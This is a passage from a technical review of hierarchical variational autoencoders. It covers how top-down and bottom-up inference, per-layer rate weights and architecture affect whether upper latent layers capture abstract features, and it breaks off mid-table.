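The encoder can sample the layers in either order. With bottom-up inference, it samples z_1 from the image, z_2 from z_1 and so on. The top layer therefore depends on the image only through a chain of noisy samples. *Ladder Variational Autoencoders* (2016) found that VAEs with this kind of encoder made only limited use of even two layers. The review *Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (2018) adds that these VAEs usually fail to learn anything meaningful with more than two.

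The Ladder VAE has the same generative model as an ordinary hierarchical VAE and differs only in its encoder, which uses top-down inference (*Latent Variable Modeling for Generative Concept Representations and Deep Generative Models*, 2018). A deterministic upward pass first computes image features for every layer. The encoder then samples from the top layer down. At each layer, it combines the estimate from the image with the prediction from the layers above, weighting each by its precision (one divided by its variance).

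Suppose the layers above predict a value of 0 with variance 1 for some latent, and the image features give an estimate of 2 with variance 0.25. The precisions are 1 and 4, so the combined estimate has mean 1.6 and variance 0.2, and this latent adds 1.7 nats to the rate. If the image features contain nothing relevant, the variance of their estimate is very large, so the combined estimate equals the prediction and the latent adds nothing to the rate.

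### Dozens of layers

Later models adopted this top-down order, including NVAE and the Very Deep VAE, both of which *Hierarchical VAE with a Diffusion-based VampPrior* (2024) names as successful deep examples. Vahdat and Kautz (2020) arranged NVAE's latents in grids of increasing resolution. For 256 × 256-pixel face photographs, they used 36 groups of latents, from 8 × 8 grids at the top to 128 × 128 at the bottom. The coarse grids are meant to capture relations across the whole image, such as an even skin tone and the symmetry of a face.

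Most of NVAE's other additions make it possible to train so many layers. The encoder outputs a shift and a rescaling of the predicted Gaussian instead of a separate Gaussian, so when the prediction moves during training, the encoder's distribution moves with it. A penalty called spectral regularisation limits how sharply each network layer's output can change when its input changes slightly. During roughly the first 25,000 training steps, NVAE balances the rate across groups so that none shuts down entirely. On CIFAR-10 photographs, most of the 30 groups ended with similar rates and one was empty. This balancing may partly explain the similar rates, so they are not evidence that each group learned its own level of abstraction.

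*Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images* (Child, 2020) used up to 78 layers. It tested depth separately from model size by making blocks of neighbouring layers independent of one another, which reduces the number of sequential steps but keeps the parameter count at 41 million. When the number of steps rose from 3 to 48, the loss on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels fell from 4.30 to 3.95 bits per colour value.

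Child's theoretical argument for adding layers gives less reason to expect abstraction. With one layer for every colour value, a hierarchical VAE can reproduce any autoregressive model. Each latent copies one colour value, the decoder copies it back, and the prior predicts each value from the ones before it. For a 32 × 32 colour image this takes 3,072 layers. The model could match the best autoregressive model's likelihood, but its top layer would hold only the first colour value of the first pixel. Child argued that a deep VAE can do at least this well and might find a more efficient representation. The loss favours that representation only if it also gives the images a higher probability.

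### When the bottom layer is enough

Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, argued that the usual training objective gives a hierarchical VAE little reason to use its hierarchy. They proved the following for Markov models at β = 1:

1. The loss can't fall below H, the entropy of the data. It reaches H only if the model generates images with the same frequencies as the data and the encoder gives the exact distribution of codes for each image.
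2. In that case, decoding a value of z_1 produces exactly the distribution of real images that share that value.
3. Now take any image, sample z_1 from the encoder, decode it to get a new image, and repeat. If this chain can get from any image to any other, it eventually produces images with the same frequencies as the data.

The chain never uses z_2 or anything above it. Zhao and colleagues ran it with a three-layer model trained on MNIST, and the digits it generated looked about as good as those from the full hierarchy.

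The result is narrower than its usual summary. In NVAE and the Very Deep VAE, the decoder depends on all the layers. Zhao and colleagues extended their proof to models of this kind, but the chain in the extended proof samples every layer from the encoder, so the proof doesn't show that the bottom layer alone is enough. Child adds that real training may not reach the optimum, and that the chain could take unacceptably long when the bottom layer has thousands of latents.

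The chain moves away from its starting image more slowly when the bottom layer holds more information. In a Gaussian example where z_1 accounts for 99% of the variance along some direction of the data, successive images have a correlation of 0.99 in that direction. The correlation with the starting image takes about 100 rounds to fall below 0.37.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't rule out an abstract top layer. A complete description of a chair includes the fact that it is a chair, so a separate layer holding only that fact is redundant for producing the picture. But that layer would still be the kind of summary people hope to find at the top.

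Zhao and colleagues also make an argument that bears more directly on abstraction. Suppose the top layer holds an object's class and the layer below holds its parts. A chair may have four legs or a swivel base, but hardly ever something in between, so the distribution of parts for a given class has several separate peaks. In most hierarchical VAEs, the distribution of one layer given the layer above is a single Gaussian, which has only one peak. At the optimum, the encoder's codes must follow the same Gaussian distributions. A hierarchy of classes and parts doesn't fit them, so the loss pushes the encoder towards some other arrangement.

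Gaussian latents make discrete choices harder to represent, but probably not impossible. The network below a Gaussian latent could turn it into a choice, for example by drawing a swivel base for positive values and four legs for negative ones. Given a picture of a swivel chair, the exact distribution of that latent would then be half a Gaussian. A Gaussian encoder can only approximate this, which would increase the loss. Child accepts that Gaussian layers restrict what his model can express, but expects depth to matter more.

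### One layer that does nearly everything

To see what each layer contributed in practice, Zhao and colleagues trained three-layer Markov models on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In these models one can write each lower layer as

z_l = μ(z_{l+1}) + σ(z_{l+1}) · ε_l

where ε_l is fresh standard Gaussian noise. They held the noise fixed in two layers, resampled it in the third and looked at how the generated images changed. New noise in the top layer changed nearly everything. New noise in the middle or bottom layer made only very minor changes, and they saw no notable hierarchy of features.

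This result is compatible with the theorem that the bottom layer is sufficient and the top one dispensable, although it looks like the reverse. The theorem is about everything that z_1 contains, including what comes from the layers above, whereas the experiment changes only the noise that enters at each layer. Suppose that z_3 is a standard Gaussian number, z_2 = z_3 + 0.1ε_2, and z_1 = z_2 + 0.1ε_1. The top layer then accounts for 98% of the variance of z_1, so new noise in the bottom layer hardly changes z_1. But because the three layers are near copies of one another, a decoder that receives z_1 alone still has almost all the information in them.

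The models were small, and the evidence consists of sample images. The networks also capped the standard deviation of the noise in the lower layers at 1 without limiting the means, which may have helped the top layer dominate.

### Empty top layers

The plain loss can also produce the opposite failure, in which the top layer collapses and only the lower layers carry information about the input. In *Improving Unsupervised Hierarchical Representation with Reinforcement Learning*, An, Li and colleagues trained five-layer models, with layers ranging from 128 latents at the bottom to 8 at the top for Fashion-MNIST. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the type of clothing from either the top layer or all the layers. There are ten types, so guessing gives 10% accuracy.

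| Model | Accuracy from top layer | Accuracy from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up hierarchical VAE | 10.7% | 80.0% |
| Ladder VAE | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Bottom-up, with added training signal | 78.2% | 84.6% |
| Ladder VAE, with added training signal | 78.5% | 84.8% |

A single-layer VAE with 8 latents reached 75.1%. So under the plain loss, the layer meant to hold the most abstract information was nearly useless for identifying the object. All the layers together gave high accuracy, but that code has 248 latents, and larger codes are generally easier to classify from. Top-down inference helped only a little, and adding layers made the plain models' top layers worse.

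An and colleagues explain that the loss directly rewards z_1 for information about the image but only penalizes the layers above it for departing from their priors. They add a signal that rewards each layer for how well the model can reconstruct the image from that layer when the model generates all the lower layers from the prior. The signal also credits each layer with the rewards of the layers sampled after it. They present this as reinforcement learning, though the model learns by ordinary gradient descent.

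In the bottom-up model, this raised the top layer's divergence from its prior from nearly zero to 41. The layer became informative about object class because training made it hold more information. A tighter rate limit would have pushed it to hold less. The top layer is also small and has to reconstruct the whole image without specific details from below. It therefore does best by encoding whatever affects the most pixels, which on Fashion-MNIST is plausibly the type of clothing.

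On CIFAR-10, the added signal raised the Ladder VAE's top-layer accuracy from 15.3% to 46.4%, but the model fit the images less well, with its likelihood worsening from 2.91 to 3.21 bits per colour value. BIVA, a hierarchical VAE that combines both directions of inference, had the best likelihood of all the models at 2.85, but a classifier working from its top layer scored only 10.4%. Choosing among these models by likelihood would therefore have selected one whose top layer was almost useless for classification.

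Small architectural choices can also leave the upper layers carrying no information. Child trained three versions of a 73-layer network on the same objective and measured how the rate accumulated from the top down. Without residual connections, which let features bypass a block of the network, the top 45 layers carried no information. With residual connections and a learned method of enlarging the coarse grids, the top 13 carried none. When the network instead enlarged the grids by repeating values, every layer carried some information and the loss was lowest. This version needed neither free bits nor a gradual increase in β.

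### Tying layers to network depth

Zhao and colleagues proposed dropping the stepwise prior. Their variational ladder autoencoder, which is a different model from the Ladder VAE, gives all its latents one standard Gaussian prior, as in a single-layer VAE. Only the networks are hierarchical. The encoder computes z_1 after a few layers, z_2 after a few more, and z_L at its deepest point. The decoder starts from z_L, processes it, adds z_{L−1}, processes the result, and so on, so z_L passes through the most layers on the way to the image and z_1 through the fewest.

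The design assumes that more abstract properties take more computation to recognise and to draw. A shallow network can shift the colour of a whole picture but can't turn a 3 into an 8. Putting the properties that need a deep network into z_L can therefore lower the reconstruction error for the same number of latents.

This sorting comes from restrictions on the networks, not from the rate. Rotating the codes so that every latent mixes several layers would not change the prior and might not change the total information, but some of the shallow networks would then have to compute functions too complicated for them. Diagonal encoder noise in single-layer VAEs similarly breaks a symmetry that the rate does not break.

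Zhao and colleagues trained the model with the ordinary VAE loss and varied the latents one layer at a time. On MNIST, with two latents per layer, the layers separated features by level of abstraction largely as hoped. The models for the other two datasets had four layers.

| Layer | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | stroke width | colour scheme | ambient colour |
| Second | width and tilt of the digit | shape variations of the same digit | skin and hair colour |
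| Third | mostly which digit it is (top layer) | which digit it is | identity of the face |
| Fourth | – | general structure of the image | pose and general structure |

The descriptions are weak evidence because they come from looking at generated images, but the contrast with the paper's three-layer Markov models is striking. Pose ended up in a higher layer than the identity of the face, and on SVHN the general layout ended up in a higher layer than the digit, which is not quite the order people would choose. The layers sort properties by how much processing they need, which matches how abstract the properties are only some of the time.

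### Disentanglement in a ladder

In their 2026 workshop paper *Beyond Flat Latent*, Liu and Han measured such models against labelled factors. They added two penalties to the ladder autoencoder, one on the total correlation within each layer and one on dependence between layers. Every model had ten latents, which the four-layer ladders divided into 4, 2, 2 and 2 from the top down. The table gives average DCI-D over five seeds.

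| Model | 3DShapes | MPI3D-Real | Cars3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Best single-layer model | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| NVAE | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Ladder autoencoder | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Ladder with both penalties | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

On the rendered scenes of 3DShapes, the plain ladder beat every single-layer model without any extra penalty. On the photographs of MPI3D-Real, it did worse than a β-VAE. Adding the penalties raised its score to 0.40, barely ahead of the best single-layer model at 0.38, which had a higher MIG (0.24 against 0.20). Without the penalties, the ladder's advantage in separating the factors of rendered scenes evidently doesn't carry over to photographs.

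Like β-TCVAE, Liu and Han's loss leaves the weight on mutual information at 1 and increases only the weights on dependence, so neither penalty is a tighter limit on the rate. The ordinary rate already discourages some duplication, because in this model the encoder's noise is independent across layers and the rate is the sum of what each layer holds separately. If three layers each hold the same nat of information about wall colour, that nat adds three nats to the rate. Raising β would increase the penalty on this duplication, but also on information that appears only once.

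NVAE's score of 0.10 is hard to interpret. Liu and Han attribute it to NVAE's stepwise prior, which lets layers jointly model an image without requiring them to hold separate factors. That may be right, but they don't explain how they reduced NVAE to ten latents. NVAE's latents normally fill grids, and a single 8 × 8 grid already has 64 of them. They also report that their comparison models have roughly 0.8 to 1.2 million parameters, while Child lists the original NVAE for CIFAR-10 at 131 million. The score therefore comes from a much smaller model whose design is unclear, and is weak evidence about NVAE as people use it.

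How the latents are divided among the layers also matters a great deal. With ten latents in total, the plain ladder's DCI-D on 3DShapes ranged from 0.40 with a 6–4 split to 0.86 with 4–2–2–2. With the penalties, the range was 0.50 to 0.92. Choosing a good split requires labelled factors. The scores can be unstable. In a separate comparison with three latents in each of three layers, the plain ladder scored 0.32, either penalty alone raised it to about 0.7, and both together raised it to 0.86. In the main test, the plain ladder with one more latent in the bottom layer averaged 0.78.

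DCI-D also can't test for levels of abstraction, because it pools the latents from all layers and would give the same score if they were shuffled among the layers. The traversals are more informative, but on 3DShapes they don't show a clear order. Liu and Han expect lower layers to control colour and other fine attributes. In the plain ladder, the top layer captured most of the factors, and wall colour appeared in all three layers. The penalty on dependence between layers reduced this duplication by concentrating wall and floor colour in the top layer, where Liu and Han would least expect them. Their four-layer model of CelebA faces came closer to the order they expected, with face width near the top, smiling below it and lighting at the bottom.

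### What very deep models put at the top

Hierarchical VAEs with stepwise priors have given better evidence that layers learn levels of abstraction than the early three-layer models led researchers to expect. Rewon Child encoded the coarse layers from 256 × 256 pixel face photographs and sampled the finer layers from the prior. The first several layers contained less than 1% of the latents but determined nearly all the global features of the face.

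The designer's choice of grid sizes mostly determines that percentage, because it counts latents rather than bits, and a 128 × 128 grid has 256 times as many positions as an 8 × 8 grid. Child also sampled the finer layers with reduced randomness, which keeps them near their most likely values and may understate how much they can change. Still, the coarse layers in this model hold the layout of the face and the finer layers add detail, so the coarse layers are neither empty nor copies of the whole image.

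Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, tested quantitatively whether different layers encode different kinds of features. Generative models often assign a higher probability to images from a different dataset than to images like those they trained on. For example, a three-layer VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST assigns a higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothes. Havtorn and colleagues suspected that the bottom layer encodes edges and strokes that occur in both datasets, and that these dominate the probability because the bottom layer has so many latents. To check, they encoded only the upper layers from the image and sampled the lower layers from the prior. The table shows the average number of bits per pixel, where fewer bits mean a higher probability.

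| Layers encoded from the image | Clothes | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.420 | 0.317 |
| Top two | 0.476 | 0.601 |
| Top one | 0.579 | 0.881 |

Without image-specific information in the bottom layer, z_1, the loss rises only slightly for clothes but nearly doubles for digits. The model could reconstruct digits well only because it encoded their details in z_1. When it has to predict those details from the higher layers, it produces something more like clothing.

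The increase in loss from dropping the bottom layer detects foreign images well. Havtorn and colleagues measured the chance that a detector ranks a random digit as more foreign than a random piece of clothing. Guessing would score 0.5, the ordinary ELBO scored 0.268, and the increase in loss scored 0.964. For a ten-layer BIVA model trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the foreign images, the corresponding detector scored 0.891.

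This is good evidence that the bottom layer holds generic detail and the layers above hold what is specific to the training data, but weaker evidence that those upper layers are semantic. The best result on clothes and digits came from dropping only the bottom layer, so the test doesn't distinguish between the upper two. Havtorn and colleagues also chose the number of layers to drop that worked best on the foreign dataset, and they used free bits and extra connections to keep the upper layers in use. A different detector, which refits the encoder to each image and doesn't compare layers, scored 0.988 on the same task.

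BIVA's reconstructions of faces suggest another reading, that the top layers keep what is common in the dataset and lose what is rare. As BIVA sampled more of the lower layers from the prior, sunglasses turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared, and a long-haired man turned into a long-haired woman. Yet a person describing an unusual face might mention the rare property first.

The strongest case for hierarchy comes from Vafaii, Yates and Butts (2023), *Hierarchical VAEs provide a normative account of motion processing*. They simulated the pattern of movement that reaches the eye of a moving observer who keeps looking at one point while an object moves through the scene. Eleven known factors determine each pattern: two for the point of gaze, three for the observer's own motion and six for the object's position and velocity. They modified NVAE so that each latent summarises its whole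 grid instead of belonging to one location, which reduced the code to 420 latents in 21 groups.

The latent groups specialised without any labels. Information about the object was mostly in the coarsest groups, at the top, and information about the observer's motion was mostly in the finest, at the bottom. Information about the point of gaze appeared in groups throughout the hierarchy. The order isn't obviously from global to local, since the observer's motion changes the whole pattern and the object changes only part of it.

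Vafaii and colleagues also trained versions of the hierarchical and single-layer models without a rate term, which helps separate the effect of rate from that of architecture. They fitted a linear regression from each code to the eleven factors. The table shows the average share of variance the regression explained. All four models had the same number of latents and about the same number of parameters.

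| | With rate term | Without rate term |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Single layer | 0.55 | 0.48 |

Without the rate term, the hierarchy scored no better than a single layer, and adding the rate term to a single layer raised the score by only 0.07. Together, the hierarchy and the rate term nearly doubled the score. A plausible reason is that the rate term encourages the layers to differ, since a lower layer adds to the rate only where it departs from the prediction made by the layer above. An autoencoder with the same layers but no rate term can repeat the same information in every layer without penalty.

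Removing the rate term in this comparison also removed the encoder's noise, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered. Each VAE's score is for its best β, which Vafaii and colleagues found using the known factors. The hierarchical model's best β was only 0.15, a tenth of the single-layer model's. Disentanglement peaked at a moderate β and then fell, as in other studies. So the rate term mattered a lot here, but the code's usefulness did not come from a very tight rate limit.

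The result also weakens Liu and Han's explanation for NVAE's low score. The modified NVAE still has a stepwise prior, yet its code was more disentangled than a single-layer VAE's on the motion data. An unmodified NVAE, with its latents still tied to locations, explained 64% of the variance in the factors, compared with 90% for the modified version. On these data, the spatial layout of the latents seems to have hindered disentanglement more than the conditional links between layers did.

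## Setting a separate rate for each layer

Most of the hierarchical models discussed so far used a single β, which penalized a nat equally in every layer. The layers could still divide the information unevenly, but nobody controlled the division. Xiao and Bamler gave each layer its own β and trained hundreds of models to see how the division affects reconstructions, generated samples and classifiers. If limiting the top layer's rate makes that layer more abstract, these experiments are a good place to look for the effect.

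### Why the encoder's order matters

Take a model with two layers, z_2 at the top and z_1 below it, and an encoder that works from the top down. The total rate is the average, over codes from the encoder, of

ln [ q(z_2|x) · q(z_1|z_2, x) / ( p(z_2) · p(z_1|z_2) ) ]

Each factor on top of this fraction has a partner below that describes the same layer, given the same layers above. Pairing them splits the logarithm in two:

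R = R_2 + R_1

R_2 = KL( q(z_2|x) ‖ p(z_2) )

R_1 = average over z_2 of KL( q(z_1|z_2, x) ‖ p(z_1|z_2) )

R_2 is the rate of the top layer, and R_1 is the additional rate from the lower layer. Neither can be negative. With more layers, the same pairing gives one term per layer.

A bottom-up encoder draws z_1 from q(z_1|x) and then z_2 from q(z_2|z_1), so its factors don't pair in this way. One can still take the ratio of q(z_2|z_1) to p(z_2), but its average logarithm exceeds R_2 by the information z_2 holds about the random noise in z_1. A β on this term would partly penalise the top layer for copying noise unrelated to the image. Xiao and Bamler point out a more practical problem. If the decoder reads only z_1, a bottom-up model can reconstruct an image by going from x to z_1 and straight back, so z_2 adds to the rate without contributing to the reconstruction.

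The product rule of probability lets one rewrite any encoder in top-down order, but this helps a designer only if the networks compute the layers in that order. The Ladder VAE's networks do, and Xiao and Bamler tested that model alongside a more general design in which a network computes z_1 directly from z_2 and the image.

### What a separate price does

Their loss has one weight for each layer:

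L = D + β_L R_L + … + β_2 R_2 + β_1 R_1

Giving every layer the same weight recovers the β-VAE. For very deep models, one suggestion is to sort the layers into a few groups and use one β per group.

An idealised example shows what the ratio of the two weights controls. In the models for colour images, z_1 is a 4 × 4 grid with 32 latents at each position, and the decoder reads only z_1. The decoder is convolutional, so each image patch depends only on nearby grid positions. z_1 therefore has to repeat any property of the whole image, such as a light or dark background, at many positions.

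Suppose that light and dark backgrounds are equally common and that z_1 records the background at all 16 positions. Each record takes 0.69 nats, so the lower layer uses 11.1 nats if z_2 carries no information about the background. If z_2 encodes the background, it uses 0.69 nats, and the 16 records in z_1 add no nats because they are predictable from z_2. This lowers the loss whenever β_2 is less than 16 times β_1. Moving a small detail at a single position into z_2 saves only 0.69 nats in the lower layer, so it lowers the loss only if β_2 is less than β_1.

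On this account, the ratio β_2/β_1 sets how widely a property must be spread over z_1 before it moves up to the top layer. The architecture determines which properties are widely spread. The background colour of a house number would meet this threshold easily, and the digit less easily.

### A ceiling on accuracy for each layer

The limit that a code's rate puts on its information about a label Y also holds for a single layer l:

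I(Y; z_l) ≤ I(X; z_l) ≤ R_L + … + R_l

Xiao and Bamler combine this with a result from a thesis by Sascha Meyen. With M classes, a classifier with accuracy a needs at least

f(a) = H(Y) + a ln a + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(M − 1)]

nats about the label. H(Y) is the uncertainty before looking at the code. The other two terms subtract the most uncertainty that can remain at that accuracy, which occurs when the errors fall evenly on all the wrong classes. For ten equally common classes, the formula gives these limits:

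| Rate down to the layer (nats) | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.51 | 50% |
| 1.00 | 69% |
| 1.76 | 90% |
| 2.30 | 100% |

If the top layer, z_2, holds 1 nat and the lower layer, z_1, adds 50, no classifier that uses only a sample of z_2 can exceed 69% accuracy. This limit doesn't apply to a classifier that uses z_1, and it stays the same however many nats the lower layer adds.

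The bound limits accuracy only at rates below about 2.3 nats, and top-layer rates in the experiments reached several tens of nats. Most differences between the trained models must therefore come from which information the latents encode and how easily a classifier can use it. Strictly, the bound also applies only to noisy samples from the encoder. Xiao and Bamler's classifiers took the most likely code for each image as input, which has no noise and can contain more information than the rate suggests.

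### A grid of 441 models

All the models had two layers. The weights β_1 and β_2 each took 21 values from 0.1 to 10, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. This gave 441 models for each pairing of dataset and architecture, one for each combination of weights. The datasets were SVHN, CIFAR-10 and a black-and-white version of MNIST.

Xiao and Bamler kept the networks small so that they could train one at every setting in the grid. The general design for colour images had about 476,000 parameters, a small fraction of NVAE's, with 32 latents in z_2 and 512 in z_1, and took about two hours to train on one graphics card. They ran each setting only once, so trends across the grid are more reliable than any single point, because Locatello and colleagues found that random seeds alone can change disentanglement scores a great deal.

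β sets the rate only indirectly, so the researchers couldn't hold the total rate fixed while varying the split between layers. Instead, they plotted each performance measure against the total rate and treated the models along the upper edge of the points as the best for their total rate.

On SVHN, neither a standard VAE nor any model with equal weights was the best at reconstruction, sampling or classification.

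### Reconstructions and samples

Reconstruction improved as the total rate grew. The theoretical lower limit on distortion depends only on the total rate, but in practice how the rate was split between layers also mattered a little. On both SVHN and CIFAR-10, models with a shared β did somewhat worse than models that had the same total rate but kept more of it in z_1.

*Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) reports even less sensitivity in models with discrete codes, which replace each latent vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Earlier work found that conditioning between two levels of such a code can shift information from the lower level to the upper one. In the 2026 paper, reconstruction accuracy was the same, within measurement error, with and without this conditioning.

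Good samples required a different division of the rate between the layers. Xiao and Bamler measured sample quality with the Inception Score, which uses a separate classifier trained on the same images as the VAE. The score is the product of diversity, which is high when the samples cover all classes evenly, and sharpness, which is high when the classifier is confident about each sample. On SVHN, the score was highest where β_2 was smaller than β_1, so that the top layer held more information than it would under a shared β, but it fell when the top layer's rate was very high and the lower layer's was low. Among three models they show side by side, the one with the best reconstructions produced the worst samples.

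The differences came mainly from sharpness, which depended mostly on the top layer's rate. Xiao and Bamler suggest that z_2 may capture higher-level concepts, which affect the classifier more. A simpler explanation is also possible. When R_1 is low, the encoder's z_1 stays close to what the model predicts from z_2, so a z_1 drawn from the prior resembles the codes the decoder was trained on. This could improve the samples regardless of what z_2 describes.

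MNIST was an exception to this pattern, with its best scores coming from a high rate in the lower layer. Xiao and Bamler think that handwriting style, a low-level property, may vary more in MNIST than the digit does, whereas house numbers also vary in high-level properties such as background colour. If so, the best place for the rate depends on how the dataset varies, and a designer can't assume in advance that the top layer is the important one.

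### Reading labels from the two layers

For the test of classification, Xiao and Bamler trained four classifiers on each layer of each model. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) separate classes with flat boundaries. The SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can draw curved ones, and the nearest-neighbour classifier looks up the five most similar codes. These are the best accuracies in *Trading Information between Latents*, in per cent:

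| | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, top layer | 28.43 | 27.87 | 77.60 | 64.25 |
| SVHN, lower layer | 45.77 | 49.81 | 59.28 | 56.49 |
| CIFAR-10, top layer | 47.36 | 46.95 | 53.15 | 44.20 |
| CIFAR-10, lower layer | 43.27 | 42.55 | 45.60 | 39.25 |

Each entry is the highest accuracy over the whole grid, so two entries in the same row may come from different models. Finding those models also required labels.

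On SVHN, which layer is more semantic depends on the classifier. The RBF classifier scored 18 points higher on the top layer than on the lower one, while the linear SVM scored 22 points higher on the lower one. At least one top layer contained enough information to identify 78% of the digits, but no linear SVM on any top layer identified more than 28%, because the digits weren't linearly separable there. Judged by a linear probe, the usual standard, these top layers would appear to contain almost no information about digit identity.

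The RBF classifier drops from 78% to 59% even though the lower layer, z_1, has more information about the image, as Xiao and Bamler note. It must have more, because the decoder receives only z_1. But z_1 also has 16 times as many latents as the upper layer. A linear classifier can give the irrelevant ones a weight of zero. The RBF and nearest-neighbour classifiers compare whole codes by distance, so hundreds of latents that describe texture and shading can outweigh the few that help identify the digit. Comparing the layers therefore also means comparing codes of different sizes.

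The CIFAR-10 results give more support to the idea of an abstract top layer. All four classifiers were most accurate when they used the top layer, by margins of 4 to 8 points, and the best result was 53%. There is no comparison with a simple compression of the same size, such as the first 32 principal components, so it's hard to say how much of this accuracy is due to the VAE.

According to the bound, the rate of the lower layer, z_1, is irrelevant to a classifier that reads the upper layer, z_2. On SVHN, the RBF and nearest-neighbour classifiers behaved roughly as the bound suggests, and their accuracy rose with the rate of z_2. For linear classifiers, and on CIFAR-10, raising the rate of z_1 also improved accuracy on z_2. This is the result most relevant to rate limits. Xiao and Bamler explain that z_2 can stay simpler when the model can store the details in z_1.

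So dividing the rate between layers can make a label easier to read from the top layer. But the improvement came from loosening the limit on the lower layer, so it does not show that a tight bottleneck produces meaning. Xiao and Bamler write that lower rates can lead to "more semantically meaningful representation spaces" and refer to these classification results. The results cover one label per dataset, and nobody measured MIG or DCI-D on these models or checked whether any single latent represented something a person could name.

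### Larger models and other ways to divide a code

In *Optimizing Hierarchical Image VAEs for Sample Quality*, Luhman and Luhman (2022) applied a separate weight to each layer of a very deep VAE with 45 million parameters. They argue that a few bits can describe an image's structure, while details too small to notice take up most of the thousands of bits in its code. As a result, training for likelihood leads the model to use most of its layers for these details.

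Luhman and Luhman chose a target share of the total rate for each layer. The shares increase from the top layer to the bottom, where the share is about 100 times the top layer's. During training, a layer's weight stays at 1 while its rate is between two thirds and four thirds of its target. Below that range the weight falls, to no less than 0.1, and above it the weight rises, to no more than 2. For example, if a layer's target is 30 nats, its weight is 0.5 when its rate is 10 nats and 1.5 when its rate is 50. Vahdat and Kautz had used similar weights early in NVAE's training to keep layers from collapsing, but Luhman and Luhman used them to choose how information is divided among the layers.

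They tested this schedule on CIFAR-10 together with a different distortion measure. They replaced a likelihood that rewards the exact brightness value with a Gaussian output that tolerates errors of about 3 brightness levels out of 255. In the table, precision measures how realistic the samples are, and recall measures how much of the data's variety the samples cover.

| | Fréchet Inception Distance | Precision | Recall | Loss (bits per colour value) |
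|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 40.66 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 3.10 |
| Schedule | 31.21 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 3.10 |
| Gaussian output | 27.49 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 4.38 |
| Both | 20.82 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 4.39 |

The schedule improved the samples, mostly by making them more varied, without reducing the likelihood. This is good evidence that the division of rate matters in a model of realistic size. But changing the distortion measure improved the distance by 13 points, compared with 9 for the schedule. With both changes, the rate fell from 1.67 to 0.64 bits per colour value, and the reconstructions still looked about as accurate. Luhman and Luhman think that such codes could also be easier to interpret, but they didn't test this.

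The number of nats in a layer also does not determine how useful they are. In *Bit Prioritization in Variational Autoencoders via Progressive Coding*, Shu and Ermon (2022) trained a Very Deep VAE as usual, measured the rate of its coarse layers, then fitted a new decoder to reconstruct the image from those layers alone. They compared it with a model trained to minimise squared error from the coarse layers at the same rate.

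| | Error, ordinary training | Error, coarse layers trained directly |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.0200 | 0.0063 |
| CelebA | 0.0274 | 0.0128 |
| LSUN bedrooms | 0.0611 | 0.0339 |

The directly trained layers had rates 3 to 5% lower, yet their errors were 45 to 69% lower. This fits An and colleagues' explanation that top layers are uninformative because the ordinary loss doesn't directly reward them for information about the image. Shu and Ermon then built a model in two stages, starting with the coarse code, and report better samples. They measure usefulness by pixel error, so their coarse layers are biased, like a single-layer VAE, towards whatever changes many pixels.

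A designer can also choose how many latents each layer gets. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, fix the total number of latents and give each layer r times as many as the layer below. With 224 latents and three layers, r = 0.1 gives 202, 20 and 2 from bottom to top, while r = 0.5 gives 128, 64 and 32. When they encoded CIFAR-10 photographs into only the top layer's latents and sampled the rest, the reconstructions were uninformative at r = 0.1 and kept more of the content at 0.5 and 0.75. They report that tuning r consistently made the models better at detecting images from other datasets.

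Their proof that a best ratio exists relies on assumptions about how a layer's usefulness changes with its size, and it doesn't identify that ratio. The number of latents is also a poor measure of rate, since some of them may have collapsed. Still, an unreadable reconstruction from two latents illustrates that a top layer can be too small to represent anything abstract.

A code can be split into global and local parts without setting a separate rate for each. *Balancing Image Compression and Generation with Bootstrapped Tokenization* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes its local tokens entirely from the global ones, so the local tokens add no information about the image and have a layer-wise rate of zero. Its loss has a single weight on the KL term, and it uses pretrained image encoders to steer what each group of tokens represents.

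### Rising β on copies of one code

These larger studies judged their models by samples, pixel error or the detection of out-of-distribution images. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) points out that the papers on NVAE and the Very Deep VAE also didn't examine how the hierarchy affects the representation's usefulness for other tasks. *Variational Autoencoders with Decremental Information Bottleneck for Disentanglement* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2023) did measure disentanglement in a model with several values of β, though its latent spaces are layers in a looser sense.

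Their model, DeVAE, tries to avoid the cost of a single high β by using a low and a high one at once:

1. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of ten latents. This is the first space, with β = 1.
2. The model multiplies each mean by one learned positive number and each standard deviation by another. The result is the second space, with β = 40. The multipliers are the same for every image.
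3. A shared decoder reconstructs the image from each space separately. An extra input tells it which space the code came from.
4. The loss adds up the distortions and the weighted rates of all the spaces.

For example, multiplying a mean of 1 by 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 by 9.5 lowers a latent's rate from 2.3 to 0.05 nats. The second space is thus a noisier copy of the first and, unlike a layer in Xiao and Bamler's models, adds no detail to it. The loss includes the full rate of each copy.

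Rescaling can't mix latents, so any match between latents and factors in the tight space also holds in the loose one. Wu and colleagues hoped that the tight space would separate the factors while the loose one kept the detail. They compared DeVAE with three other models, using ten seeds each. One of them, DynamicVAE, has a single space and a β that starts high and falls during training.

| | MIG, dSprites | Error, dSprites | MIG, 3D Shapes | Error, 3D Shapes |
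|---|---|---|---|---|
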